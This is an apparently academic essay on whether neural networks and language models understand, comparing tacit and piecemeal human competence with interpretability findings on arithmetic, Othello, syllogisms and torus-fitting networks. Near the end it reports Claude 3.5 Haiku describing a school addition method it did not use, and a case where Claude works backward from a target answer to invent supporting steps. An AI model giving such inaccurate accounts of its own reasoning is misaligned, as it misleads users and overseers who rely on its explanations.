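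A critic can therefore object that the same-standard argument moves from understanding how to do something to understanding a subject. On this reading, the argument is that the catcher understands how to catch and her skill is tacit, so tacit competence can be understanding, and therefore a machine with a tacit competence in physics may understand physics. Zhang and colleagues describe a driver, Bob, who has an excellent record because he obeys the prompts of a safety system, although he is bad at explaining safe driving or even recognising it. We might say that he understands how to drive safely with the system's help, but it would be a mistake to infer that he understands road safety.

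The objection succeeds against any version of the argument that relies on catching or on how infants learn to walk. But the premise could still be true, because its defender can choose cases in which people understand more than how to do something.

For tacit understanding, she can use the person with the orrery, who understands why Mars seems to go backwards but cannot put it into words, and the fluent speaker, who understands what people say to her as well as how to talk. For piecemeal understanding, she can use the coconut seller, whose way of adding up prices gave him a good reason for the price of four coconuts, even though he went wrong with the school method. She can also use physicists, who understand both the year and the tides even though they explain them with incompatible models of the Earth.

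Strevens himself makes the case for non-reductive understanding. As far as anyone knows, general relativity is a fundamental theory. If so, no deeper law explains it, and nobody understands why it is true. He says physicists still understand other things *with* it, by using it to explain them. All explanation by laws would then stop at laws that nobody can derive, so being unable to derive a law does not by itself show that someone who uses it understands nothing.

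The argument needs only one good counterexample for each feature, so these may be enough. A critic might still say that a machine whose competence is tacit, non-reductive and piecemeal has a weaker claim to understanding than any of these people, since it has all three features at once. The best answer is the less educated speakers whom Ewa Dąbrowska tested. Their grammar may have had all three features too, and they still understood most of what other people said to them, but nobody has settled whether their grammar was piecemeal.

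The defender could also argue that the kinds of understanding are less separate than the critic supposes. In *The Unity of Understanding*, Bengson opposes the common tendency to divide the understanding of scientists, musicians, athletes and mechanics into different kinds. A mechanic who understands how to repair engines usually also understands engines, because repairs go wrong in ways that no routine covers. Even an infant who judges how far she can lean without toppling is sensitive to how her reach depends on her balance. If understanding is a grasp of how things depend on one another, she has a little of it. This is plausible for skills that adapt to changed conditions, but the infant's understanding is still very limited, since she can tell that a toy is out of reach but has no idea why leaning further would make her fall.

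## One standard for people and machines

In a debate at the Central European University, the philosopher Tim Crane warned against judging by behaviour alone whether a machine thinks. According to Kurier's newspaper report *Kann KI denken?*, the philosopher Simon Rippon replied that much of human intelligence works unconsciously too, which blurs the line between thinking and simulating it.

People could draw two different conclusions from Rippon's reply. The defensive one is that a machine may be thinking even though it works without awareness. The positive one is that the machine thinks as we do because it resembles us in this respect. People could also use the same-standard argument to draw these two conclusions about understanding, but only the defensive one follows from the argument's premises.

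Fluent speakers understand their language even when they cannot state its rules, so a machine's inability to explain how it does something does not show that it lacks understanding. To conclude that the machine does understand, we would need the further premise that tacit competence is always understanding. That premise is false, since people digest food without being able to say how, and digestion is not a form of understanding.

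A weaker argument for machine understanding treats the resemblance to people as evidence rather than proof. But a shared feature is evidence of understanding only if it is more common in things that understand than in things that don't. Suppose that 90 per cent of things that understand something cannot state what guides them, and that things that understand nothing, such as thermostats, never can. Then, on learning that a machine's competence is tacit, we should multiply the odds that it understands by 0.9, which lowers a probability of 50 per cent to about 47. The resemblance therefore counts slightly against the machine. The human cases show only that the 90 per cent figure should not be zero, as it would be if a critic were right that tacit competence is never understanding.

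AlphaFold 2, a neural network, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and a high proportion of its predictions appear to be very accurate. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that one could perhaps even say it understands protein folding. AlphaFold's inability to state a single principle of folding doesn't rule this out, since a fluent speaker may be unable to state the rules of her grammar. But this comparison doesn't show that AlphaFold does understand folding. For that, we would need evidence about the network's internal workings, or about how it handles proteins unlike any in its training.

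### Unfair comparisons

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) points to human shortcomings to defend deep neural networks against four common criticisms: they need too much data, tiny changes to a picture can fool them, nobody can interpret them, and they find tricks for scoring well instead of solving the problem. He argues that critics compare what machines actually do with an inflated picture of what people can do, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. He says he is not trying to establish a deep similarity between networks and people.

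His reply about interpretation, that human decisions are opaque too, is close to the first premise of the same-standard argument. The shoppers who never suspected that the stockings' position had influenced their choice are a good example.

The reply about data is less convincing, at least for some tasks. Buckner argues that people learn from more examples than we usually suppose. This is plausible for seeing, since a child who turns a cup in her hands sees it from hundreds of angles. But AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, trained on more than 160,000 recorded human games and then played over 100 million against versions of itself. Lee cannot have played more than 50,000 games in his life, so he would have had to go over each game 2,000 times to close the gap.

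Buckner also sets aside three criticisms that bear more directly on understanding, treating them as open empirical questions. The criticisms are that networks cannot combine what they represent in new ways on the spot, apply a strategy to a very different task, or tell causes from correlations.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies Buckner's charge to grammar. Linguists often excuse a person's mistakes as performance errors, but a critic may take any mistake by a language model as proof that it lacks the grammar. It would be fair to discount errors by both when something other than grammatical knowledge interfered, or to count errors by both under matched conditions. Ferreira's undergraduates, who misread some passive sentences, would fail a test that required near-perfect scores.

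*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two further ways to judge models unfairly. One is to assume that a model that fails a task always lacks the ability the task was meant to measure. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching a verb to its subject across nested clauses, as in "The keys that the man by the doors holds are rusty." But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

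The wording of a test can matter as much as the preparation. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They also checked which sentence a model gave the higher probability. Models often did better by the second method. A model may therefore follow a rule of grammar and still do badly when asked about it, much as Reed's catchers ran to the right place and then described their own gaze incorrectly.

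This defence has limits, because almost any failure could be blamed on the test. Some models do well at letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) but worse when researchers shuffle the alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues say that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models they tested did badly and which the puzzle isn't meant to test. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. The counting excuse is more doubtful than the lack of practice, because working out what comes next in an unfamiliar order is quite close to what the puzzle measures.

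The other unfair practice, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to assume that a model doesn't really have an ability if it succeeds by a different method from ours. They see no reason to deny that a model can add if it uses a general procedure that no person uses. One objection is that human thinking is the only yardstick available, because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language. They reply that it is a sensible place to start looking, but that nobody should turn its details into requirements.

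*Agentic Large Language Models* compares this bias to what the primatologist Frans de Waal calls "anthropodenial" and says that it includes holding models to standards that people would not meet either. A critic who treats the scientific ideal as the minimum for understanding applies such a standard, because most people fall short of that ideal on most subjects.

### The body and the community

In *Turing's Mistake*, the computer scientist Peter Denning (2026) argues that tacit knowledge is essential to human intelligence and that machines can never have it. On this view, tacit knowledge is a strength that only people have, rather than a shortcoming they share with machines. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the mistake in the title is the assumption behind Alan Turing's 1950 work that human intelligence can exist without a body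 and so could arise in software. In an earlier column, Denning also claimed that machines cannot read the context in which people use them.

Hubert Dreyfus had given a more detailed argument for a similar conclusion in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI programs of the time applied explicit rules to stored facts, and Dreyfus asked how such a program could find the facts that matter in a given situation. It could use a rule about relevance, but that rule would hold only in some situations, so the program would need another rule for when to use it, and then another. This regress resembles Ryle's but is harder to escape, because a program of this kind has to look up its rules, while people may be able to use what they know without consulting it.

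Dreyfus thought that people avoid the problem because they have bodies and needs, and are always in the middle of doing something. What counts as a chair depends on our bodies, and he pointed out that chairs would be no use for sitting if our knees bent backwards like a bird's. A tired person who walks into a room notices the chair without searching through what she knows about furniture. Dreyfus called this everyday skill "coping" and believed that all explicit understanding, including science, depends on it.

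In the 1992 edition, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks escape the regress, because they can learn from examples without storing rules. He now worried about how they would generalise. Any two situations are alike in countless ways, and a network might respond to likenesses that no person would think important. He expected that a network would generalise as we do only if it had a body and needs much like ours.

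Harry Collins also thinks machines lack something tacit, but he locates it in society rather than in the body. He discusses Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and had never learned to use her hands, yet she spoke fluently and intelligently, having learned from people who talked and read to her. Collins himself spent years among gravitational-wave physicists and learned to talk about their work without doing any of it. In a test reported in 2006, nine researchers in the field compared his written answers to technical questions with those of a specialist. Seven could not tell who was who, and the other two took Collins for the physicist.

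These cases suggest that people can learn a great deal about a subject by talking about it, even with little physical experience of it. That seems to support the case that language models can understand a subject, since they train on far more text than anyone could read. But Collins does not think text is enough. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argued that no computer would be fluent in a natural language until it was fully embedded in human society.

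Language models have since become fluent writers without living in any society, so the prediction looks wrong as it stands. Collins can reply that they borrow their fluency from the people who wrote their training text, but on his own account people borrow from their society too, so borrowing cannot be the difference. A better answer is that people take part in a society, where others correct them and they help change the customs they learn. Models get some correction too, when people rate their answers during training, but very little compared with someone growing up among other people.

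### Text without its context

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt argues that words have no meaning without context, and that language models have only co-text, the text around a word. Context, as he uses the term, includes co-text but also the situation, the writer's purpose, and the shared world in which people use the word. For example, "This is a very insightful paper" may be praise or sarcasm, depending on who says it to whom.

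Durt is answering Christopher Manning, a language-processing researcher, who points out that someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai learns part of what the word means from hearing that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Manning concludes that language models also learn meanings through the connections between words. Durt replies that the definition helps a person only because she already understands some of the words in it. If she knew every word only through its connections with other words, she would be like someone who knows no Chinese looking at a Chinese book. Even if she knew everything about how the characters combine, she would have little idea what the book was about. A child can learn "cat" from a single example because the furry animal is part of her world before she has a word for it.

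Durt thinks that models do more than parrot their training text. The patterns in that text reflect the lives of the people who wrote it, so a model that recombines them can make up for much of the missing context, especially when a human reader supplies the rest.

Durt is less convincing when he says that adding sensors and motors would make no fundamental difference, because the model would only receive more data that relates to other data. A person's optic nerve also carries only pulses, which her brain relates to other pulses, and she would not notice if someone replaced them with perfect artificial signals. If receiving only such signals rules out context for a robot, it seems to rule it out for the child with the cat. Durt might answer that the child, not her brain, meets the cat. He would then have to explain why a robot that had lived in the same house for years could not meet the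 cat too.

All four critics can hold people and machines to the same standard, since nearly all people have a body, a society and a shared world. But they still have to show that understanding depends on these things, and human cases can test that. Madeleine, for example, understood a great deal although her body gave her much less experience of the world than most people have.

### Polanyi's paradox

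In 2014 the economist David Autor named an old obstacle to automation "Polanyi's paradox". Traditional programming requires someone to write down every step of a task, but people cannot write down the steps of what they know only tacitly, such as how to recognise a face or write a persuasive paragraph. If traditional programming were the only way to give a machine a skill, Denning would be largely right about tacit knowledge.

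Machines can learn through training to do things that people cannot fully explain. Go masters rely on judgement that they cannot fully put into words, and nobody wrote that judgement into AlphaGo as a set of rules. Examples and practice games gave the program something that serves the same purpose, and it beat Lee Sedol by four games to one.

Autor expected training to overcome the paradox only in part. A network trained on thousands of pictures of chairs learns what chairs look like, but he pointed out that a chair is something made for sitting on. Toilets and traffic cones both look a little like chairs, and one has to think about the human body to realise that the cone would make a bad seat. Current language models can explain what is wrong with sitting on a traffic cone, though Dreyfus would object that they have learned about sitting only from text.

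His reply shows the limits of the appeal to training. AlphaGo's victory shows that a machine can get the results of tacit knowledge, but not that it gets them the way people do, or that a body and a community are unimportant. The victory also leaves open whether a trained network has tacit knowledge or only behaves as if it did.

### Three conditions for tacit knowledge

Budding addresses this last question with Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. On this account, tacit knowledge of a rule requires a single state or mechanism behind all the performances the rule covers. In 1990 Davies set three conditions for a neural network to tacitly know a rule, and concluded that typical networks do not meet all three. Budding argues that language models can. She illustrates the conditions with a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin".

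The condition of *semantic description* requires the network's inputs and outputs to represent something. Budding thinks a language model easily meets this condition because its inputs and outputs are words, which refer to things by convention. Neither Davies nor Budding explains what representing involves, so Durt could object that the words represent something only to the people who read them.

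The condition of syntactic structure requires inputs with similar meanings to share some property that leads the network to process them in the same way. Davies thought that networks don't meet this condition. A network represents a word by a pattern of activity, and the pattern for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so nothing is exactly the same in both. Budding proposes a weaker condition, that inputs with similar meanings have *nearby* patterns. Language models meet this weaker condition, because the lists of numbers that represent similar words are close together.

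*Causal systematicity* requires a network to use a common mechanism to get the answer for every sentence that depends on the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris. A network that had memorised the sentences one by one would fail.

For the last condition, Budding relies on experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They corrupted the model's activations until it could no longer complete a sentence correctly, then restored them bit by bit to see which ones brought back the right answer. The ones that did were in certain components of the middle layers. The researchers then changed the weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The model gave the new answer when they reworded the question, and mostly gave its old answers about other things. When the new city was Berlin, the model generated text in which people walking to the tower pass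 the Brandenburg Gate. Changing the weights and checking which answers change is roughly Davies's test for telling a rule from a list.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary. It comes from a single early model, and some edits did not carry over to other wordings or changed answers they should have left alone. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other parts of the model worked about as well as editing the parts Meng's method had picked out, so the method may not show where a fact is stored.

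Her weaker version of the second condition relies heavily on these experiments. Davies wanted a property that would guarantee common processing, but nearness doesn't, because two nearby patterns might still go through different mechanisms. Only interventions like Meng's can show whether they do.

The experiments also mostly test one fact in many wordings, whereas each state in Gareth Evans's speaker serves ten sentences with different meanings. A machine with one entry for each landmark and a good way of recognising reworded questions would do well on these experiments. The Brandenburg Gate example suggests that GPT-J has more than that. But in 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues found that such edits often fail to change other facts that should change too, as one would expect if much of the knowledge is piecemeal.

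Budding also uses "tacit" in a different sense from the one that applies to a ball catcher. She means that an observer cannot simply read the rule off the network's weights. GPT-J can output the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, whereas the catcher cannot state what guides her. So Budding has not shown that language models have the catcher's kind of knowledge. She has given some reason to think that GPT-J did more than recite memorised sentences, which is better evidence for understanding than any resemblance to human shortcomings.

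### Whether anything would pass

Many systems so far still fail to count as understanding, even when machines are judged by the same standard as people. A sceptic may fear that the standard will keep dropping until anything passes, if the answer to every objection is that some person has the same shortcoming. But Budding's conditions rule out a network that has memorised its answers one by one, and Millière and Rathkopf say that a model with a giant table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a new sum.

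The sceptic might answer that these requirements will have to be dropped too. For almost any requirement, we can probably find somebody who doesn't meet it and still understands something. The person with the orrery cannot explain what she has seen, and the coconut seller did not notice that his two answers conflicted. But even if no single requirement is necessary, that doesn't mean something could understand without meeting any of them. If a university has no compulsory courses, there might be a graduate who never took each particular course, but nobody would graduate without taking any. A machine that had every human shortcoming at once might similarly fail to understand, even though no single shortcoming would disqualify it.

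The threshold for understanding also matters less if understanding comes in degrees. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that mental abilities vary even among people. They think many critics wrongly treat these abilities as all or nothing. If they were, any significant gap between people and a model on some task would prove that the model lacked the ability entirely.

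This view does not imply that everything understands at least a little, because Freeborn's definition excludes the passive walker. But anyone who counts a thermostat's metal strip as an internal model has to credit the thermostat with a tiny amount of understanding.

### Whether people understand less than they suppose

Someone who is certain that only the scientific ideal counts as understanding can instead apply that standard to people as well as machines, and conclude that people understand much less than they suppose. This position is consistent, and for some subjects it is partly true. Many of the people Rozenblit and Keil tested reached the same conclusion about themselves after trying to explain how a zip works. Buckner calls neural networks an unflattering mirror because looking for their faults can make us notice our own.

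But if tacit and piecemeal understanding doesn't count as understanding in people or machines, then Kepler did not understand the motions of the planets, and perhaps no native speaker understands English. This standard would not help a critic who wants to place people above machines, because hardly anybody would be left who understood anything. We would also need a new word for what distinguishes Kepler from someone who has never looked at the sky, or a native speaker from a tourist with a phrase book, and people would soon ask whether machines had that quality.

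## Piecemeal mechanisms in neural networks

Most neural networks are patchworks in the sense that the function they compute consists of flat pieces that meet at their edges, like a dome built from flat panels. This is because their units pass on only positive totals. Freeborn accepts this description but does not think it rules out understanding, because enough flat pieces can follow a smooth shape very closely. He cares whether the pieces together capture a real regularity, and he looks at four cases in which we know what that regularity is.

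### A torus and an orbit

A torus has the shape of a ring doughnut. In Freeborn's example the ring has a radius of 2 and the tube a radius of 0.7, so a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) lies on the surface when

*F* = (2 − √(*x*² + *y*²))² + *z*² − 0.7² = 0

*F* is negative inside the tube and positive everywhere outside it, including in the hole (at the very centre it is 3.51). He trained a small network to output *F*, using the values of *F* at 262,144 points in a cube around the torus. Nothing in the training stated that the shape has a hole. He then used a standard program to find the surface where the network's output is zero and cover it with triangles. The number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2 for a sphere and 0 for a surface with one hole, and it was 0 for the network's surface.

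The network has 4,481 adjustable numbers, so it cannot have stored the 262,144 values one by one, but the formula needs only two, the radii. Freeborn concludes that the network understands, in his sense, that the torus has one hole. This is doubtful, because the network only outputs a number for each point, and another program has to find the surface and count its holes. Freeborn includes that program in the system when he describes the experiment, but in a note he calls it the investigator's tool. If it is only a tool, the network has a good model of the torus but does not meet his fourth condition, which requires it to derive the property itself.

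Freeborn's second case is the orbit of Mars. He trained two systems on some of Brahe's observations, from 12 dates when Mars stood opposite the Sun and 10 other dates. One system had no built-in geometry and learned a curve of Mars's position in the sky against the date. Freeborn credits it with learning several real regularities, including the planet's backward loops. It is hard to see how it could have learned the loops from these dates, since each loop lasts about ten weeks and the oppositions are about 780 days apart. In any case, nothing in this system corresponds to an ellipse or to the Sun's place in it.

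The other system had Kepler's ellipse and his law of equal areas built in. Training only had to adjust a few quantities, such as the orbit's shape, orientation and period. It arrived at a period of about 687.05 days and an eccentricity of about 0.096, against modern values of 687 and 0.093. An eccentricity of 0.096 means that Mars is 21 per cent further from the Sun at its furthest point than at its nearest.

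Freeborn admits that this system had much of Kepler's insight built in, but replies that Kepler did not search through all possible curves either. Kepler did, however, choose which curves to try, and he tried an egg-shaped one before settling on the ellipse, whereas Freeborn gave the network the ellipse. The experiment shows that a network can do a lot when given the right variables, but not that it would find them on its own.

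An experiment reported by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in 2025 suggests that learning to predict does not reliably teach a network the underlying laws. They trained a network on the paths of planets in many simulated solar systems, and it became good at predicting where the planets would go next. Then they trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. The formula that best fitted its answers was not Newton's, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

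### From a list to a rule

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, much as a clock does with 12. So 110 + 5 gives 2. There are 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Freeborn trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 60 per cent of them and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got nearly all the training pairs right but did badly on the unseen pairs, as a system with a list of memorised answers would. After much more training, its score on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly perfect. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

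In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues had taken a similar network apart and found that it adds by rotation. Suppose that the number *a* stands for a turn through *a*/113 of a circle. Turning by *a* and then by *b* gives the turn for *a* + *b*, and because a complete turn makes no difference, any extra 113 disappears by itself. The network scores each possible answer *y* by adding up terms of the form

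cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *y*)/113)

for a few different whole numbers *k*. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when *a* + *b* − *y* is 0 or 113. For 110 + 5, the correct answer, 2, therefore scores 1 on every term. With *k* = 1, the wrong answer 3 scores 0.998, which is almost as good, but with *k* = 40 it scores −0.61. Several values of *k* together make the right answer stand out. One procedure now covers all 12,769 pairs.

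This is the clearest case of a network that stops being piecemeal. Nanda and colleagues found that their network discarded its memorised answers once it had the general procedure, whereas Shtulman and Valcarcel's undergraduates seemed to keep their old intuitions alongside the science. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions, helped the network make this change during training. According to Freeborn, the network would go on memorising indefinitely without it. The task also has a simple rule that the network can represent, and many tasks may not have one.

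### The board inside Othello-GPT

Freeborn's last case is a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never showed it the board or the rules, yet it nearly always predicted legal moves. A probe could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of about 2 per cent. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe read a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. This worked even for boards that no real game could reach.

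So a single internal board seems to guide every prediction. But *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) mentions another study of such a network, which found that it predicts legal moves with many separate heuristics. Both findings can be true, because a network may have one model of the board and still use many narrow rules to work out what is on it and which moves are legal. Whether we call a competence piecemeal can depend on the level of detail at which we examine it.

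### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Freeborn bases his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis on these and other cases. He proposes that neural networks often acquire real understanding, in his thin sense, but that it typically falls short of the scientific ideal in three ways.

Neural networks usually make predictions without deriving them from anything more basic. Training rewards a network for accurate predictions, however it reaches them, so the network will use any cue that works on the training examples. For example, a network might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them and then miss a cow on a beach.

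A network's symbols also rarely match the subject's natural variables, though this isn't necessarily a serious fault. For example, the Othello network represents the discs as "mine" and "theirs" rather than as black and white. That makes sense for a player, but it made the network's representation of the board harder for researchers to find.

Finally, its understanding is only weakly unified. Freeborn borrows a test from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part lends no support to the others. The network that adds modulo 113 was close to monstrous while it was memorising, because a correct answer to 3 + 4 was no reason to expect a correct answer to 50 + 60. After grokking, a correct answer to one sum is evidence that the network will get the others right.

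He explains that patchworks are common because training improves a network in small steps. The network often reaches a set of local tricks before a general rule, and once those tricks have made the error small, there is little pressure on it to reorganise. Gary Marcus, for example, trained a network on even numbers to output whatever number it received. It worked on new even numbers nearby but gave nonsense answers for odd numbers. Adolph's infants also did much worse outside what they had practised, judging gaps well when sitting but badly when crawling.

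The hypothesis that understanding is *often* fractured is hard to test. No single network can refute it or do much to confirm it, so we would need to know how common unified and fragmented networks are. Freeborn's four cases don't establish this, and in two of them the network ends up with a fairly general mechanism. His best evidence for fragmentation comes from other people's work on how language models do arithmetic.

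### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic researchers published a study of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation and traced which features contributed to the answer.

For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Its features respond to numbers near 36 and near 60, and make answers around 92 more likely. The other path uses only the last digits. It has a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Neither path is enough alone, but together they determine the answer, because 95 is the only whole number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

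This procedure never carries a one. The size estimate already includes the extra ten, so the last-digit path does not have to add it. If the estimate were too inaccurate, we would expect the answer to be wrong by exactly ten.

The last-digit feature was also active in quite different texts, so the model had not simply memorised this sum. One text cited volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, and to predict the year of that volume, the model has to add 36 to 1959. Each path therefore covers many cases, and on Freeborn's definition a piece like that can contribute to understanding.

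When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers had found a different process inside the model. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations, but had to learn to calculate in its own way during training. Many people also give plausible but false accounts of how they did something, as the ballplayers and shoppers did.

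Unlike the ballplayers, who had no correct theory of catching, the model described a method that works and that it could follow if it wrote out the steps. Its mistake was about which method it had just used. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* includes a more worrying case, in which Claude starts from the number a calculation ought to reach and then finds steps that lead there. A reader who trusted those steps would wrongly take them as the basis for the answer.

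### Many heuristics or one adder

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the parts of four other language models that do simple arithmetic. They found that about 200 neurons (individual units) in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5 per cent of each layer, were enough to account for most correct answers. They could match 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a heuristic, a simple pattern that the neuron responds to. For example, one neuron is active for 226 − 68 because the answer lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to features such as an even first number.

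Each heuristic makes a set of answers slightly more likely, and the right answer ends up the most likely because more heuristics favour it. Suppose one heuristic favours answers from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three.

To check that the heuristics produce the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums to which the heuristic applied, and by less on other sums. The model still got many of the affected sums right, partly because other heuristics favoured the right answer. Sums the model got wrong had slightly more heuristics than those it got right, but together these heuristics gave the right answer less support.

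They also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through its training. Its heuristics built up gradually, with no sign of a general method replacing them, unlike with addition modulo 113. They conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising arithmetic or using a general algorithm.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more orderly mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. To work out which month comes six months after August, for example, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February in later layers. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could naturally have counted round it, like the network that adds by rotation modulo 113.

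The evidence comes from copying activations between questions. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14 or sometimes, for unclear reasons, 114. The same part of the model also adds days of the week and hours of the day.

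Most of the adding happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of one layer. When Feucht and colleagues switched these off, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95 to 24 per cent. When they switched off all the others in the layer instead, it fell only to 86. The 28 neurons form groups, and each group works out the remainder when the sum is divided by a number such as 2, 5, 10 or 20. For 6 + 8, these remainders are 0, 4, 4 and 14. The groups for small numbers seem to make neighbouring wrong answers less likely. Without the two neurons that distinguish odd sums from even ones, the model gives more probability to answers such as 13 and 15.

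The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Llama-3.1-8B is a close relative of one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues examined, and a neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 could count as a heuristic in their account and as part of the group that divides by 10 in the other. The studies differ on whether the parts share a common principle. Nikankin and colleagues describe their heuristics as unrelated. In the other account, every group does the same thing with a different number filled in, much like Kitcher's patterns of argument. The adder also passes a version of Evans's test, because the model uses the same few neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

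So addition in this model looks fairly unified, but arithmetic as a whole does not. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45 per cent of the neurons important for each of the four basic operations mattered only for that operation. We should also be careful about generalising from Feucht and colleagues, who studied one model and did not work out how that model gets from 14 to February.

The model often fails at that last step. In many of the month questions it got wrong, it had computed the right sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October, but did not convert it to June. It also answered 82 per cent of questions correctly when the gap was no more than a year, yet it could not do the equivalent sums when the researchers asked for the remainder after dividing by 12. Similarly, the children in the markets of Kolkata and Delhi could do difficult calculations about goods but not the same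 calculations in the form schools use. The model's arithmetic is less piecemeal than theirs in another respect, because it uses the same method of adding for dates and written sums, while the coconut seller used different methods for different kinds of problem.

### When mechanisms disagree

The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku help each other, but some mechanisms work against each other. Anthropic's researchers found that Haiku has features, active by default, that make it say it cannot answer a question. Other features suppress these when the model recognises a name. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku did not recognise the name and said it did not know. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he did not write. Recognising his name was apparently enough to suppress the features that should have made it decline. When the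 researchers weakened the effect of recognising the name, the model eventually declined to answer.

Haiku recognises a name separately from recalling facts about the person, and it can treat a name it recognises as one it has facts about. People make a similar mistake when they assume that they understand a familiar device. But the people Rozenblit and Keil tested lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain how the device worked, whereas Haiku had already given its answer.

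A more serious conflict arises in reasoning. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. A valid syllogism can have a false conclusion, as in "No mammals can fly; some bats can fly; so some bats are not mammals", and an invalid one can have a true conclusion, as in "All birds have eyes; sparrows have eyes; so sparrows are birds". In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people to judge such arguments by logic alone. The table shows how often they accepted the conclusion.

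| Argument | Believable conclusion (per cent accepted) | Unbelievable conclusion (per cent accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89 | 56 |
| Invalid | 71 | 10 |

People were sensitive to logic, since they accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones whether or not the conclusions were believable. But they accepted more invalid arguments with believable conclusions than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that large language models also do worse when logic and plausibility conflict.

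Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas looked for the cause inside GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They first gave it syllogisms made of letters, such as "All A are B; all B are C; so all A are …", and found a circuit that suppresses the shared term, B, leaving C as the answer. Their interventions showed that the circuit was necessary for the right answer and largely sufficient to produce it. When they used real words instead of letters, the circuit was still there, but other components that carry general knowledge also influenced the answer and could favour a more plausible ending.

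This is good evidence that a model can contain a mechanism that follows the form of an argument and still give an answer that ignores it. But the mechanism is narrow. Suppressing the repeated term completes this kind of argument correctly but would not reveal that the argument about sparrows is invalid. Kim and colleagues also found that the mechanism worked only for syllogism forms that the model already handled reasonably well, and they do not think it is a general grasp of logic.

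People may have a similar conflict. In 2005 Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes gave people only ten seconds for each syllogism and found that belief influenced their answers more and logic less, just as the scientists in Kelemen's study accepted more bad explanations when they had to hurry. This suggests that people respond quickly to whether a conclusion is plausible and more slowly to an argument's logical form. But nobody can switch off the components of a person's reasoning one at a time, so the evidence for two mechanisms is less direct in people than in GPT-2. The people in these experiments also understood the sentences about bats and vitamins well enough, so this kind of conflict does not rule out understanding.

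Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury whose members are replaced each morning and who share notes left on a table. The model's layers work in sequence, and the mechanisms in each layer read from and add to a shared record. Some mechanisms are like expert jurors, while others rely on surface cues, like jurors who judge witnesses by their manner. No mechanism directs the rest, and if one group were missing, others would do its share of the work. Together they must still produce a single output, and much depends on whether the right information reaches the mechanisms that need it.

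### A shared workspace

Most of these results come from models that are smaller or older than those in wide use today. Freeborn's torus network has a few thousand weights, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Larger models might have circuits that are more general, or they might only have a larger number of specialized ones. Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in Llama3-70B, which is much larger than their other three models, but it dates from 2024.

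In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a study of Claude that bears on how a model's separate mechanisms work together. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) draws on global workspace theory, from the neuroscience of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain does many specialised things at once without our awareness, and a small part of the resulting information enters a shared workspace, where it becomes available for speech, planning and reasoning.

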